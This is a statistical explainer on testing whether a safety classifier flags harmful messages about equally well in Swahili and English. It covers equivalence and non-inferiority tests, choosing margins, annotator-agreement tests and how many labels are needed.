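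Collecting more labels for the same messages would barely help. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand labels per message would together provide less information than 40 independent labels. Extra labels make each message's reference label more reliable, but the company should combine them into one label and count the message once. The same applies to running an LLM judge ten times on each message, which shows how stable its verdicts are but doesn't add new messages.

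The formula also applies to different messages that share a template or an author. Suppose staff fill five templates with ten names each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.8. The design effect is then 8.2, so the 50 messages provide about as much information as six independent ones.

When groups differ in size, discarding labels from a large group can make the estimate more precise. Suppose ten of the company's 50 harmful messages come from one user, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, while the other 40 come from different people. The sum of the 50 results has a variance of 40 + 10 × 5.5 = 95 instead of 50, so the effective sample size is 50 × 50/95, or about 26. If the company discarded nine of that user's messages, it would have 41 independent messages, and a single user would no longer determine a fifth of the result.

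The correlation within groups is rarely known in advance, and a few groups are not enough to estimate it well. Clustered standard errors don't require choosing a value, because they estimate the shared variation from the data. For each pair of results in the same group, they multiply the two deviations from the overall average, then add up these products. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that, in small samples, intervals based on these standard errors still contained the true value less often than intended. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate came close to the intended coverage at every sample size. However, that model matched the process that generated the data, which no company can count on with real messages. When messages come from only a handful of users or templates, it is safer to find messages from more of them.

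## How can comparable performance be tested?

Researchers usually compare two percentages with a significance test, which gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true values were equal. If the classifier catches 44 of 50 harmful messages in Swahili and 450 of 500 in English, the p-value is about 0.66. Researchers normally call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The company could therefore truthfully report no significant difference between the languages, but that would be very weak evidence that the classifier performs comparably in both.

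### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A significance test limits how often a company reports a difference that doesn't exist, but not how often it misses a real one. If the true sensitivity were 0.90 in English and 0.85 in Swahili, a test on 500 harmful messages in English and 50 in Swahili would give a non-significant result about 78% of the time. If the true sensitivity in Swahili were 0.80, the result would be non-significant about 44% of the time. If the classifier flagged 90% of the English sample and 41 of the 50 Swahili messages (82%), the p-value would be 0.08.

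Collecting less data makes a non-significant result easier to get. If the company had labelled only 20 harmful Swahili messages and the classifier had flagged 16, its sensitivity would be ten points lower than in English, but the difference would not be significant (p = 0.15). With very large samples, even differences that few people would care about can be significant, such as a drop from 90.0% to 89.5% with 50,000 harmful messages in each language.

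Researchers in other fields also commonly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, criticise the same reasoning in medicine, where researchers declare a cancer model fair because its performance does not differ significantly between groups of patients.

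### Non-inferiority and equivalence

The remedy is to assume that the classifier is unacceptably worse in Swahili and see whether the data contradict this. Before it sees the results, the company must choose a margin m, the largest acceptable drop in sensitivity. Let d be the true sensitivity in the target language minus the true sensitivity in the reference language.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data reject it |
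|---|---|---|
| Difference | d = 0 | d ≠ 0 |
| Non-inferiority | d ≤ −m | d > −m |
| Equivalence | d ≤ −m or d ≥ m | −m < d < m |

With the last two tests, too little data makes comparability harder rather than easier to show. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures*, which compares manual and automated laboratory tests, notes that a large standard deviation gives a sample no advantage in an equivalence test.

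Watson and colleagues use the ratio of two sensitivities rather than the difference. With a ratio, however, the verdict can depend on whether one counts hits or misses. They give the example of sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.90. The ratio of these sensitivities, 0.83, looks tolerable, but the ratio of the corresponding miss rates, 0.25 and 0.10, is 2.5. The difference is 15 percentage points for both hits and misses.

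The standard equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing how the body absorbs two versions of a drug. It tests separately against the lower and upper limits:

z₁ = (observed difference + m) / SE and z₂ = (observed difference − m) / SE,

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The company can claim equivalence at the 5% level if z₁ is above 1.645 and z₂ is below −1.645. Running two tests requires no correction, because both have to succeed. If the true difference lies at one of the limits, the test against that limit will wrongly succeed about 5% of the time, and the other test can only make a false claim less likely.

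A confidence interval gives the same result. A 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side, so both one-sided tests succeed exactly when the whole interval lies between −m and +m. A 95% interval is equivalent to two tests at the 2.5% level, which is stricter. Non-inferiority needs only the first test, so only the lower end of the interval matters.

Testing in one direction is enough if the company's concern is that Swahili users get less protection than English users. Higher sensitivity in Swahili would not in itself harm them, and if it came from flagging everything more readily, that would show up as lower specificity. Both directions matter when the classifier grades a chatbot in safety tests. If it catches a larger share of harmful responses in Swahili than in English, the chatbot will look less safe in Swahili even if it behaves the same in both languages.

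### The company's result

The observed difference is 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02. The simplest standard error, which follows the textbook formula for a single percentage, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 50) = 0.048.

About 92% of the variance comes from the Swahili sample, so labelling more English messages would hardly reduce it. The 90% interval is −0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.048, or −9.9 to +5.9 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, the classifier passes both the non-inferiority test and the equivalence test, though the lower limit is only 0.1 points inside the margin.

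Robert Newcombe's interval, published in 1998, leads to the opposite verdict. It starts from a Wilson interval for each language, in this case at 90%, and combines the distances between the observed shares and their limits. If p is the observed share, l the lower Wilson limit and u the upper one, the lower limit for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²],

where 1 stands for Swahili and 2 for English. The lower Wilson limit is 0.784 in Swahili and the upper one is 0.920 in English, so the result is −0.02 − √(0.096² + 0.020²), or −11.8 points. The upper limit is +4.2 points. A loss of more than 10 points therefore remains plausible, and the classifier fails.

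| | Normal approximation | Newcombe's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval, in points | −9.9 to +5.9 | −11.8 to +4.2 |
| Non-inferior with a 10-point margin? | Yes | No |
| Equivalent with a 10-point margin? | Yes | No |
| Non-inferior with a 5-point margin? | No | No |
| Equivalent with a 5-point margin? | No | No |

### Why the method changes the verdict

Under the null hypothesis, the classifier's sensitivity is at least 10 points lower in Swahili than in English, which puts it near 0.80. The normal approximation instead calculates the spread of Swahili results as if the true sensitivity were 0.88. Results from samples of 50 vary more at 0.80 than at 0.88, so the approximation underestimates how often an unacceptable classifier would reach 44 out of 50 by chance.

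Score tests correct this directly. They find the pair of sensitivities exactly 10 points apart that fits the data best, here 0.804 and 0.904, and calculate the standard error from those values. It comes to 0.058 instead of 0.048. The observed difference is 8 points better than the margin, so

| | Standard error | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.048 | 1.67 | 0.047 |
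| Score test | 0.058 | 1.39 | 0.083 |

Farrington and Manning's test uses this standard error. Miettinen and Nurminen's version differs only by a correction for sample size, which is negligible with 550 messages. The 90% interval based on the score test runs from −11.8 to +4.2 points, the same as Newcombe's after rounding.

The stricter methods, Newcombe's interval and the score test, are more trustworthy here than the normal approximation. Suppose the true sensitivities were exactly 0.90 and 0.80, so the classifier should fail with a 10-point margin. In an exact calculation for samples of 500 and 50, the normal approximation would pass it about 8% of the time, although the intended error rate is 5%. The stricter methods would pass it between 4% and 5% of the time.

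The same choice of method has affected the conclusions drawn from real medical trials. Flandre (2011), in *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, applied several methods to 18 datasets from 11 trials. The main methods agreed in 16 datasets, mostly because the observed difference was far from the margin. In the other two, only the normal approximation showed non-inferiority. In one of these, the new treatment succeeded in 88.0% of patients and the old one in 93.8%, with a margin of 12 points. The normal approximation gave a lower limit of −11.8 points for the difference, while the other methods gave −12.1 or −12.2.

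"Exact" methods can give very different intervals for the same data, so the label alone doesn't make one the best choice. In a trial with about 85 patients per group and equal success rates, Flandre obtained −5.6 to +5.7 points with Chan and Zhang's exact method and −15.0 to +15.0 with another. He considers Chan and Zhang's method about as suitable as Newcombe's and Farrington and Manning's. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* advises against the normal approximation and lists free software for the alternatives. A spreadsheet is enough to calculate Newcombe's interval.

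The company should choose the method, the confidence level and the margin in advance, because trying several methods and reporting the one that passes would raise the error rate again. Most of the trials that Flandre examined used 95% intervals, which correspond to a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. At that level, the company's classifier would fail even with the normal approximation, which gives a lower limit of −11.4 points.

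### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The test shows that a classifier is inferior only if the whole interval lies below −m, so failing a non-inferiority test is not enough to show inferiority. The table below compares several possible Swahili results with 450 out of 500 in English, and gives Newcombe's 90% interval and the verdict with a 10-point margin for each.

| Flagged in Swahili | Observed difference | 90% interval, in points | Verdict |
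|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0 | −9.4 to +5.6 | Equivalent |
| 860 of 1,000 | −4 | −6.8 to −1.0 | Worse, but equivalent within the margin |
| 44 of 50 | −2 | −11.8 to +4.2 | Inconclusive |
| 40 of 50 | −10 | −20.9 to −2.0 | Worse, but unclear whether by more than the margin |
| 35 of 50 | −20 | −31.6 to −10.3 | Worse by more than the margin |

The company's result is inconclusive because the data are consistent with both a loss of more than 10 points in Swahili and slightly better performance. One more flagged message would have changed the verdict to equivalent, so a pass with 50 messages would have been fragile.

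A result can be both "worse" and "equivalent" when the sample is large enough to detect a loss smaller than the margin. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, found this pattern when they gave language models logic puzzles in English and Korean. For the 12 models that performed above a minimum level, accuracy in English was between 2.7 points lower and 5.0 points higher than in Korean. All 12 passed equivalence tests with a margin of 10 points, fixed beforehand. The largest gap, 49.5% in English against 44.5% in Korean on 2,400 puzzles per language, would have a 90% interval of roughly 2.6 to 7.4 points if the puzzles were independent. That interval would exclude both equal accuracy and a gap of 10 points.

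Inconclusive results are common, even in careful work. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 audit, examined whether technical choices in testing a language model affect its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. One part compared three pairs of conditions on 198 difficult science questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answers. The researchers registered a margin of 0.015 in advance, and all three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, which changed the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are), the interval for the difference in scores excluded zero, so the researchers could tell which condition was better but not whether the difference exceeded the margin.

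The audit used the same approach to reach firm conclusions about other comparisons. Returning only the most probable answer tokens changed another calibration measure by at most 0.00006, far inside a margin of 0.02, while changing how confidence values were combined altered it by 0.15 to 0.29. If the researchers had only looked for significant differences among the three pairs, they would have reported one effect and two cases of "no effect", although 198 questions were too few to support either claim of no effect.

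### When the messages are translations of each other

The tests so far assume independent samples. If the company runs the classifier on 50 English messages and their Swahili translations, it should use a paired test, which takes the discordance rate into account. In the two paired examples described earlier, that rate was 6% (case A) and 22% (case B).

McNemar's test is the best-known test for such data, but it tests for a difference. It compares the number of messages flagged only in English with the number flagged only in Swahili, and ignores the rest. The score test that Toshiro Tango published in 1998 tests for non-inferiority. Its statistic is

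z = (observed difference + m) / √[(2q − m − m²) / n],

where n is the number of pairs and q is the estimated share of messages that the classifier flags only in English, assuming a true loss of exactly m.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only in English | 2 | 6 |
| Flagged only in Swahili | 1 | 5 |
| Observed difference, in points | −2 | −2 |
| McNemar's test, p-value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
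| Estimated q with a 10-point margin | 0.111 | 0.173 |
| Tango's test, z | 1.69 | 1.17 |
| Tango's test, one-sided p-value | 0.046 | 0.12 |

McNemar's test can't distinguish the cases, since the changes nearly cancel out in both. Case A narrowly passes Tango's test and case B fails it, but neither passes with a 5-point margin.

McNemar's test can also find a difference where an equivalence test succeeds. Choi and colleagues had matching English and Korean items for three kinds of puzzle. McNemar's test found differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and paired equivalence tests with the 10-point margin succeeded. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) also uses a paired TOST for its main results, with an independent version as a check.

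Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, shows that two models can have similar overall scores but differ on many individual items. Two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between the versions and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance or included the item-by-item results needed for a paired test.

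### Both sensitivity and specificity must pass

A classifier that flags every message has perfect sensitivity, so it would pass a non-inferiority test on harmful messages alone. The company therefore needs a second test, with its own margin, on harmless messages. Suppose the classifier leaves 45 of 50 harmless Swahili messages unflagged and 450 of 500 harmless English ones. Newcombe's interval for the difference in specificity is −9.4 to +5.6 points, so the classifier passes with a 10-point margin. The company still can't claim comparable performance overall, because the classifier failed the sensitivity test.

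Each test should use the full 5% significance level. As with TOST, no correction for multiple testing is needed because both tests must succeed. This requirement makes success harder. If a classifier has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

*Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* (Shan, Amei and Young, 2015) uses a more lenient rule, which a company should avoid. It sets the error rates of the two tests so that their product is 5%, which allows about 22% for each. This keeps the overall error rate at 5% if sensitivity and specificity both fall short by exactly their margins. But if sensitivity falls short by exactly its margin and specificity is excellent, the classifier will almost always pass the specificity test, so it will pass overall about 22% of the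 time.

Their own example shows the danger. They compared two scans for recurrent cancer in 11 patients with a recurrence and 25 without, using a margin of one percentage point for both measures. Their preferred method gave a combined p-value of 0.042, which they counted as showing non-inferiority. Each scan found 8 of the 11 cancers, but the two scans disagreed on six of the 11. A paired score test on sensitivity alone gives a p-value of about 0.48, so there is almost no evidence against a loss of sensitivity of more than one percentage point.

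Their simulations are more useful for checking whether the normal approximation behind paired score tests works in small samples. With 5-point margins and an intended error rate of 5%, the approximate joint test had an actual error rate of 12.9% with 20 harmful and 20 harmless items, and 8.2% with 50 of each. Exact versions stayed below 5%. The company would therefore need to run an exact test before relying on the narrow pass in case A.

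### Testing against a fixed floor

The company could also leave English out of the test and require a minimum sensitivity in Swahili, such as 0.80. The null hypothesis is that the true sensitivity is 0.80 or lower. A classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.80 would flag at least 44 of 50 messages 10% of the time, so the company's result doesn't pass at the 5% level. Forty-five flagged messages would have been just enough, with a p-value of 0.048. The actual result would pass if the minimum were 0.75, with a p-value of 0.02.

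A performance floor is often closer to what users need than a non-inferiority test, because a classifier can pass that test and still protect people badly in both languages. It also avoids the uncertainty in the English result, although that uncertainty is small with 500 English messages.

Passing a floor does not establish that performance is comparable, however. If the company improved the English sensitivity to 0.97 and left the Swahili sensitivity at 0.85, the classifier's true sensitivity would still be above a floor of 0.80 in both languages, but it would miss harmful messages five times as often in Swahili as in English. A company has to pass both the floor and the non-inferiority test to claim that the classifier is good enough and works about equally well in the two languages.

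## How large a gap can still be called comparable?

The company's Swahili result of 44 out of 50 was inconclusive with a margin of 10 points but would have passed with a margin of 12, because the lower limit of the interval was −11.8. The margin is how much worse the protection of Swahili speakers may be before the company stops calling it comparable. No statistical method can determine the right margin, because that is a judgement about harm and fairness.

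The company therefore has to set the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it can nearly always find one just wide enough for the classifier to pass. A 12-point margin would allow the classifier to miss 22% of harmful messages in Swahili if it misses 10% in English, and few people would have agreed to that in advance. Choosing 12 points in advance because 50 labels can't support a stricter margin is also a mistake, since it bases the margin on the sample size instead of on how large a gap is acceptable.

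### Counting missed messages and false alarms

A drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85 raises the share of missed messages from 10% to 15%, a 50% increase. If Swahili speakers send 2,000 messages about self-harm in a month, the classifier misses 300 of them instead of 200. A 10-point margin would allow sensitivity to fall to 0.80, at which the classifier misses 400.

Whether 100 more misses are acceptable depends partly on the false alarms that avoiding them would cause. The company could lower its Swahili threshold until sensitivity is back at 0.90. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier threshold example, this raises the false positive rate from 10% to 15%. When 5% of messages are harmful, each additional harmful message caught brings 19 more false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.05%, roughly that of live traffic, it brings about 2,000. If a false alarm only shows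 someone a helpline number, 19 is acceptable. If a person has to review each one, 2,000 is probably too many. A company that can accept the additional false alarms should lower the threshold rather than accept the additional misses.

The same arithmetic applies to the margins for sensitivity and specificity. A company that allows a 5-point loss in both treats one missed message as equal to 19 false alarms at 5% prevalence, and to about 2,000 at 0.05%. Suppose it actually considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms. At 5% prevalence, losing 5 points of sensitivity then does as much damage as losing 26 points of specificity, so sensitivity needs the tighter margin. At 0.05%, the same loss of sensitivity does only as much damage as losing a quarter of a point of specificity, so specificity needs the tighter margin.

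### Absolute and relative margins

Suppose the company decides that the lowest acceptable sensitivity in Swahili is 0.85 when sensitivity in English is 0.90. It could express this as a difference of 5 points, a ratio of the two sensitivities, a ratio of the two miss rates, or an odds ratio, where the odds are hits divided by misses (9 in English and 5.7 in Swahili). All four rules give the same minimum for Swahili when English sensitivity is 0.90. The table shows the minimum under each rule for other English sensitivities.

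| Margin | English 0.70 | English 0.90 | English 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 points lower | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.940 |
| At least 94.4% of the English sensitivity | 0.661 | 0.850 | 0.935 |
| At most 1.5 times as many misses | 0.550 | 0.850 | 0.985 |
| Odds ratio of at least 0.63 | 0.595 | 0.850 | 0.984 |

When English sensitivity is near 100%, two of the four rules are much more lenient than the other two. At 0.99, a 5-point margin lets the classifier miss six times as many harmful messages in Swahili as in English, and the ratio of sensitivities is even more lenient. The ratio of misses and the odds ratio allow a loss of only about half a percentage point. At an English sensitivity of 0.70, the order reverses, and the ratio of misses is the most lenient rule.

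An absolute margin limits how many more people go without help, while a limit on the ratio of misses restricts how unequally the classifier treats speakers of the two languages. Both matter for self-harm, so the company could require that sensitivity be at most 5 points lower than in English and the miss rate at most 1.5 times as high. The ratio limit becomes very demanding as the English classifier improves. If English sensitivity is 0.99, the limit requires at least 0.985 in the other language. A sample of 50 harmful messages can't show this, because catching all 50 supports a sensitivity of only 0.94.

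### What medical regulators require

Regulators of medicines have dealt with this problem for decades, because a new drug is often compared with an established one instead of a placebo. In its 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials, the US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes two margins. M1 is the established drug's entire assumed benefit over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. A new drug that loses all of M1 may be no better than a placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss, and it can't be larger than M1. Trials of heart drugs have often set it at half of M1. The international guideline ICH E10 likewise bases the margin on statistical reasoning and clinical judgement, and calls for a conservative choice when the evidence is uncertain.

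For a classifier, the equivalent of a placebo is the protection Swahili speakers would otherwise have. Suppose a list of Swahili keywords catches 60% of harmful messages with the same rate of false alarms as the classifier. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 then improves on the list by 30 points, and a margin of half that benefit is 15 points. A classifier that only just meets this margin has a sensitivity of 0.75, which is clearly better than the keyword list, but it misses two and a half times as many harmful messages as the English classifier. M1 is therefore useful for deciding whether to deploy a classifier at all, but "comparable" needs a stricter margin.

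Medical statisticians also warn of biocreep, in which small losses add up because each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last approved one. The same can happen when a company adds languages. Suppose it compares Swahili with English, then Kinyarwanda with Swahili, and so on, and true sensitivity is 5 points lower each time. With a 10-point margin and large samples, every comparison will probably show non-inferiority. By the fourth new language, sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, and the classifier misses three times the share of harmful messages that it misses in English.

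Comparing every language directly with English prevents this, but the English classifier can drift too. If an update lowers its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85, a Swahili classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 comes within 5 points of it, even though the Swahili classifier has not improved. The company should keep the original English result as a second reference, or combine the margin with a fixed floor.

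### Taking the margin from human disagreement

People who label messages also disagree with each other, so one could call a classifier acceptable if it disagrees with them no more than they disagree among themselves. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an equivalence test for language models that label text.

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human labellers.
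2. Replace one person's labels with the model's, calculate alpha again, and repeat this for every person in the group.
3. Draw items at random with replacement, recalculate all the alphas on the same items, and do this several hundred times (the bootstrap).
4. Take a second group of people who labelled the same items, and multiply the gap between the two groups' alphas by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. The result is the margin.
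5. Use TOST to check whether the average alpha with the model is within this margin of the average alpha without it.

They tested GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets.

| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
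| Alpha with one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| TOST p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| TOST p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on films and failed on political statements, which the researchers attribute to the difference between matching popular taste and checking facts. But the political results don't support much of a conclusion. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the margin, and came closer to passing than the model did. Replacing one person out of 43 changes only about 2% of the labels, so the quality of the replacement hardly matters. The margin also had a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten runs, almost as large as the margin, so in some runs the margin was probably close to zero and almost nothing could have passed.

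Another problem is that the published formula for the standard error uses the number of bootstrap samples in place of the sample size. Anyone could therefore make the standard error smaller by drawing more bootstrap samples, without labelling any new items. On the film ratings, p-values did tend to fall as the number of bootstrap samples rose.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with one labeller at a time. For each item, they count how many of the other labellers agree with the model and how many agree with that labeller, and whichever has more agreement wins the item. The model beats the labeller if the share of items it loses, minus the share it wins, is significantly below a margin ε. The model passes if it beats at least half of the labellers after a correction for multiple comparisons. The test needs at least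 three labellers and about 50 to 100 items.

The margin ε represents the money and effort that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 when the model would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.2 for experts. These values make sense for a researcher who needs cheap labels, but they are nearly the reverse of what a safety classifier needs, because the tasks that require experts are often those in which mistakes do the most damage.

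A margin of 0.2 can be very lenient when harm is rare. Suppose three experts correctly label 100 messages, ten of them harmful. A classifier that never flags anything loses to each expert on those ten messages and ties on the other 90. Its net loss is 0.10, half the margin, and the one-sided p-value is below 0.001. Under the test, it therefore beats all three experts and passes, despite a sensitivity of zero. If half the messages were harmful, its net loss would be 0.50 and it would fail. The paper's appendix contains a modification for imbalanced labels, and the test is unsuitable for safety data without either that modification or a balanced sample.

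The test can be hard to pass on suitable data. In one dataset, experts rated ten aspects of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. All six models failed on four of them, and the aspects where models failed often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

### A margin that grows with disagreement

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, developed a version that also works when different people label different items. The team includes all three creators of the earlier test. In each bootstrap sample, they draw three human labels per item, calculate alpha, replace one label per item with the model's and calculate alpha again. With panels of three, the margin is

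0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel).

Alpha is allowed to fall by up to 0.02 if human alpha is 0.80, and by up to 0.054 if human alpha is 0.46, the average that Kumar and colleagues reported for PolyGuard. The model passes if the change in alpha plus the margin is positive in at least about 95% of the bootstrap samples. The margin shrinks in proportion for larger panels, because one label in ten affects alpha less than one in three. This corrects the weakness that let random labels do so well among 43 people. Running more bootstrap samples doesn't make it easier to pass, because it only makes the estimate of the 5% point more precise.

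There is some evidence that accurate models pass the test and inaccurate ones fail. One of the 20 datasets, a set of small photographs, has independent correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person on it, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people mostly agreed about these photographs (human alpha was 0.88), so the result shows little about tasks on which people often disagree. On nine datasets where both tests could run, the new test and the earlier one gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed the new test and none passed the earlier one.

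Omar and colleagues also propose an equivalence version, which rejects a model that raises agreement by more than the margin. It is meant for studies in which the variation between people is itself of interest. Adding this condition while keeping the factor of 0.1 reduced one pass rate from 0.984 to 0.030, but this was for simulated models that made fewer errors than the simulated people, which an equivalence test is supposed to reject. But even with a slightly larger factor of 0.125, models exactly as error-prone as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. For a self-harm classifier the condition is rarely useful, because being more consistent than the labellers is usually an advantage.

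A group-wise version runs the test separately within each group of labellers. Omar and colleagues tried it on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when all the ratings were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three each failed narrowly among Latinx raters. With 13 tests, a narrow failure somewhere is not surprising. Agreement was also below 0.2 in eight groups, and the researchers advise against using the test below that level.

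### Why noisy labels can hide a weak classifier

If a company treated English and Swahili as separate groups and called the classifier comparable when it passed in both, each language would have its own margin, and the language with less consistent labels would have the wider one.

Omar and colleagues derive a formula that gives the size of this effect. If the model uses each label as often as people do, and panels have three labels, the margin allows the model to disagree with people up to 15% more often than people disagree with each other. Suppose that half the messages in each sample are harmful, that people and the classifier make mistakes independently, and that their mistakes are equally frequent on harmful and harmless messages. Suppose also that English labellers are right 95% of the time and Swahili labellers 84%, the earlier estimate for PolyGuard's annotators.

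| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each labeller | 95% | 84% |
| Human alpha | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Two people disagree on | 9.5% of messages | 26.9% of messages |
| Classifier may disagree with a person on | 10.9% of messages | 30.9% of messages |
| Lowest classifier accuracy within the margin | 93.4% | 78.1% |

With enough messages, a classifier that is 94% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Swahili would pass in both languages, although it makes more than three times as many mistakes in Swahili. A classifier that is 85% accurate in both would fail in English and pass in Swahili. Both comparisons would be wrong, even though human agreement in both languages is well above the recommended minimum alpha of 0.2. That minimum protects only against useless models. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in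 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05.

Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak labellers to make a model look good. They recommend always reporting human agreement and, if it is low, using a margin below 0.1 and more items. A company can create the same problem unintentionally if it finds three trained counsellors for English but three crowd workers for Swahili. Inconsistent labellers can also make a good model look worse. They make the outcome on each item of the alternative annotator test more random, so the model may fail for lack of evidence.

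Disagreement between human labellers is more useful for showing how small a gap the company can measure. The company could have two Swahili teams label the same messages independently, then calculate the classifier's sensitivity against each team's labels. If sensitivity is 0.88 with one team's labels and 0.81 with the other's, the choice of labellers alone changes it by more than a 5-point margin. The company should then clarify the policy or train the teams before testing. Widening the margin to 7 points instead would accommodate the poor labels by allowing the classifier to perform worse for Swahili speakers.

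## How many labels are needed?

Before labelling starts, the company can use its chosen margin to calculate how many labels the test needs. The number also depends on the power it wants, which is the probability that the test passes a classifier whose true performance gap between languages is within the margin. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. With much less power, even a classifier that works equally well in both languages will often get an inconclusive result.

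### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the company labels n harmful messages in each language, drawn independently. Let p₁ be the true sensitivity in Swahili, p₂ the true sensitivity in English, and g the true loss, p₂ − p₁. The standard error of the observed difference is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

The non-inferiority test passes if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above −m. If the company repeated the study many times, the observed differences would follow a bell curve centred on −g, and 80% of them would be above −g − 0.842 × SE. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the pass mark:

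−g − 0.842 × SE = −m + 1.645 × SE, so m − g = (1.645 + 0.842) × SE.

Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (m − g)².

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.645 for a one-sided error rate of 5%, and larger for a stricter test |
| z₂ | 0.842 for 80% power, 1.282 for 90% |
| p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) | how much the results vary by chance: 0.18 if both sensitivities are 0.90 |
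| m − g | the distance between the true loss and the margin |

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a free online tool for planning medical trials, uses the same formula. If sensitivity is 0.90 in both languages, the company needs the following number of harmful messages per language.

| Margin | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 112 | 155 |
| 5 points | 446 | 617 |
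| 2 points | 2,783 | 3,854 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the margin. Validating a weaker classifier also takes more labels, since results vary more when sensitivity is closer to 0.5. With a sensitivity of 0.70 in both languages, a 5-point margin requires 1,039 harmful messages per language for 80% power.

An equivalence test needs more labels than a non-inferiority test because it can fail in either direction. When there is no true gap, Sealed Envelope accounts for this by splitting the 20% risk of failure between the two sides. Reaching 80% power with a 5-point margin then takes 617 harmful messages per language. With 446, each of the two one-sided tests would fail 20% of the time, so the equivalence test would succeed only about 60% of the time.

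### A small true loss makes a large difference

The table above assumes that the classifier works equally well in both languages. If it is slightly worse in Swahili, the true loss is closer to the margin, and the test needs far more data to tell the two apart. The numbers below assume a 5-point margin and an English sensitivity of 0.90.

| True sensitivity in Swahili | Harmful messages per language for 80% power |
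|---|---|
| 0.92 | 207 |
| 0.90 | 446 |
| 0.89 | 727 |
| 0.88 | 1,344 |
| 0.87 | 3,140 |
| 0.86 | 13,009 |

*Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, explains that medical researchers usually assume the two treatments are equally effective, and that a trial needs considerably fewer patients if the new treatment is slightly better. Sealed Envelope also advises assuming equal success rates unless there is good reason not to. There is often good reason to expect a difference between languages, since the models Du and colleagues tested were on average 3.5 points less accurate outside English. A company that expects a 2-point loss but plans for none would label 446 harmful messages per language and have a power of only 42%.

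If a pilot suggests a loss of 4 points, the company would do better to spend money on improving the classifier than on labelling 13,000 harmful messages in each language to show that the loss is less than 5 points.

### What small studies can achieve

The same formula gives the power of a study whose size is already fixed. The table shows the probability of passing a non-inferiority test when both languages have the same number of harmful messages and English sensitivity is 0.90.

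| Harmful messages per language | 10-point margin, no true loss | 10-point margin, true loss of 2 points | 5-point margin, no true loss | 5-point margin, true loss of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 51% | 36% | 21% | 12% |
| 100 | 76% | 57% | 32% | 17% |
| 200 | 95% | 82% | 51% | 25% |
| 500 | over 99% | 99% | 84% | 45% |

With 50 harmful messages per language and a 10-point margin, a classifier that works equally well across languages passes the test about half the time. With a 5-point margin, it fails about four times out of five.

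All these figures are approximate because the formula treats the observed differences as following a bell curve. *artbin* (Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues, 2023), a paper describing software for planning trials, suggests distrusting the results when any expected count is below about 5. With 20 harmful messages and a sensitivity of 0.90, the expected number of misses is 2, so the first row is only a rough guide.

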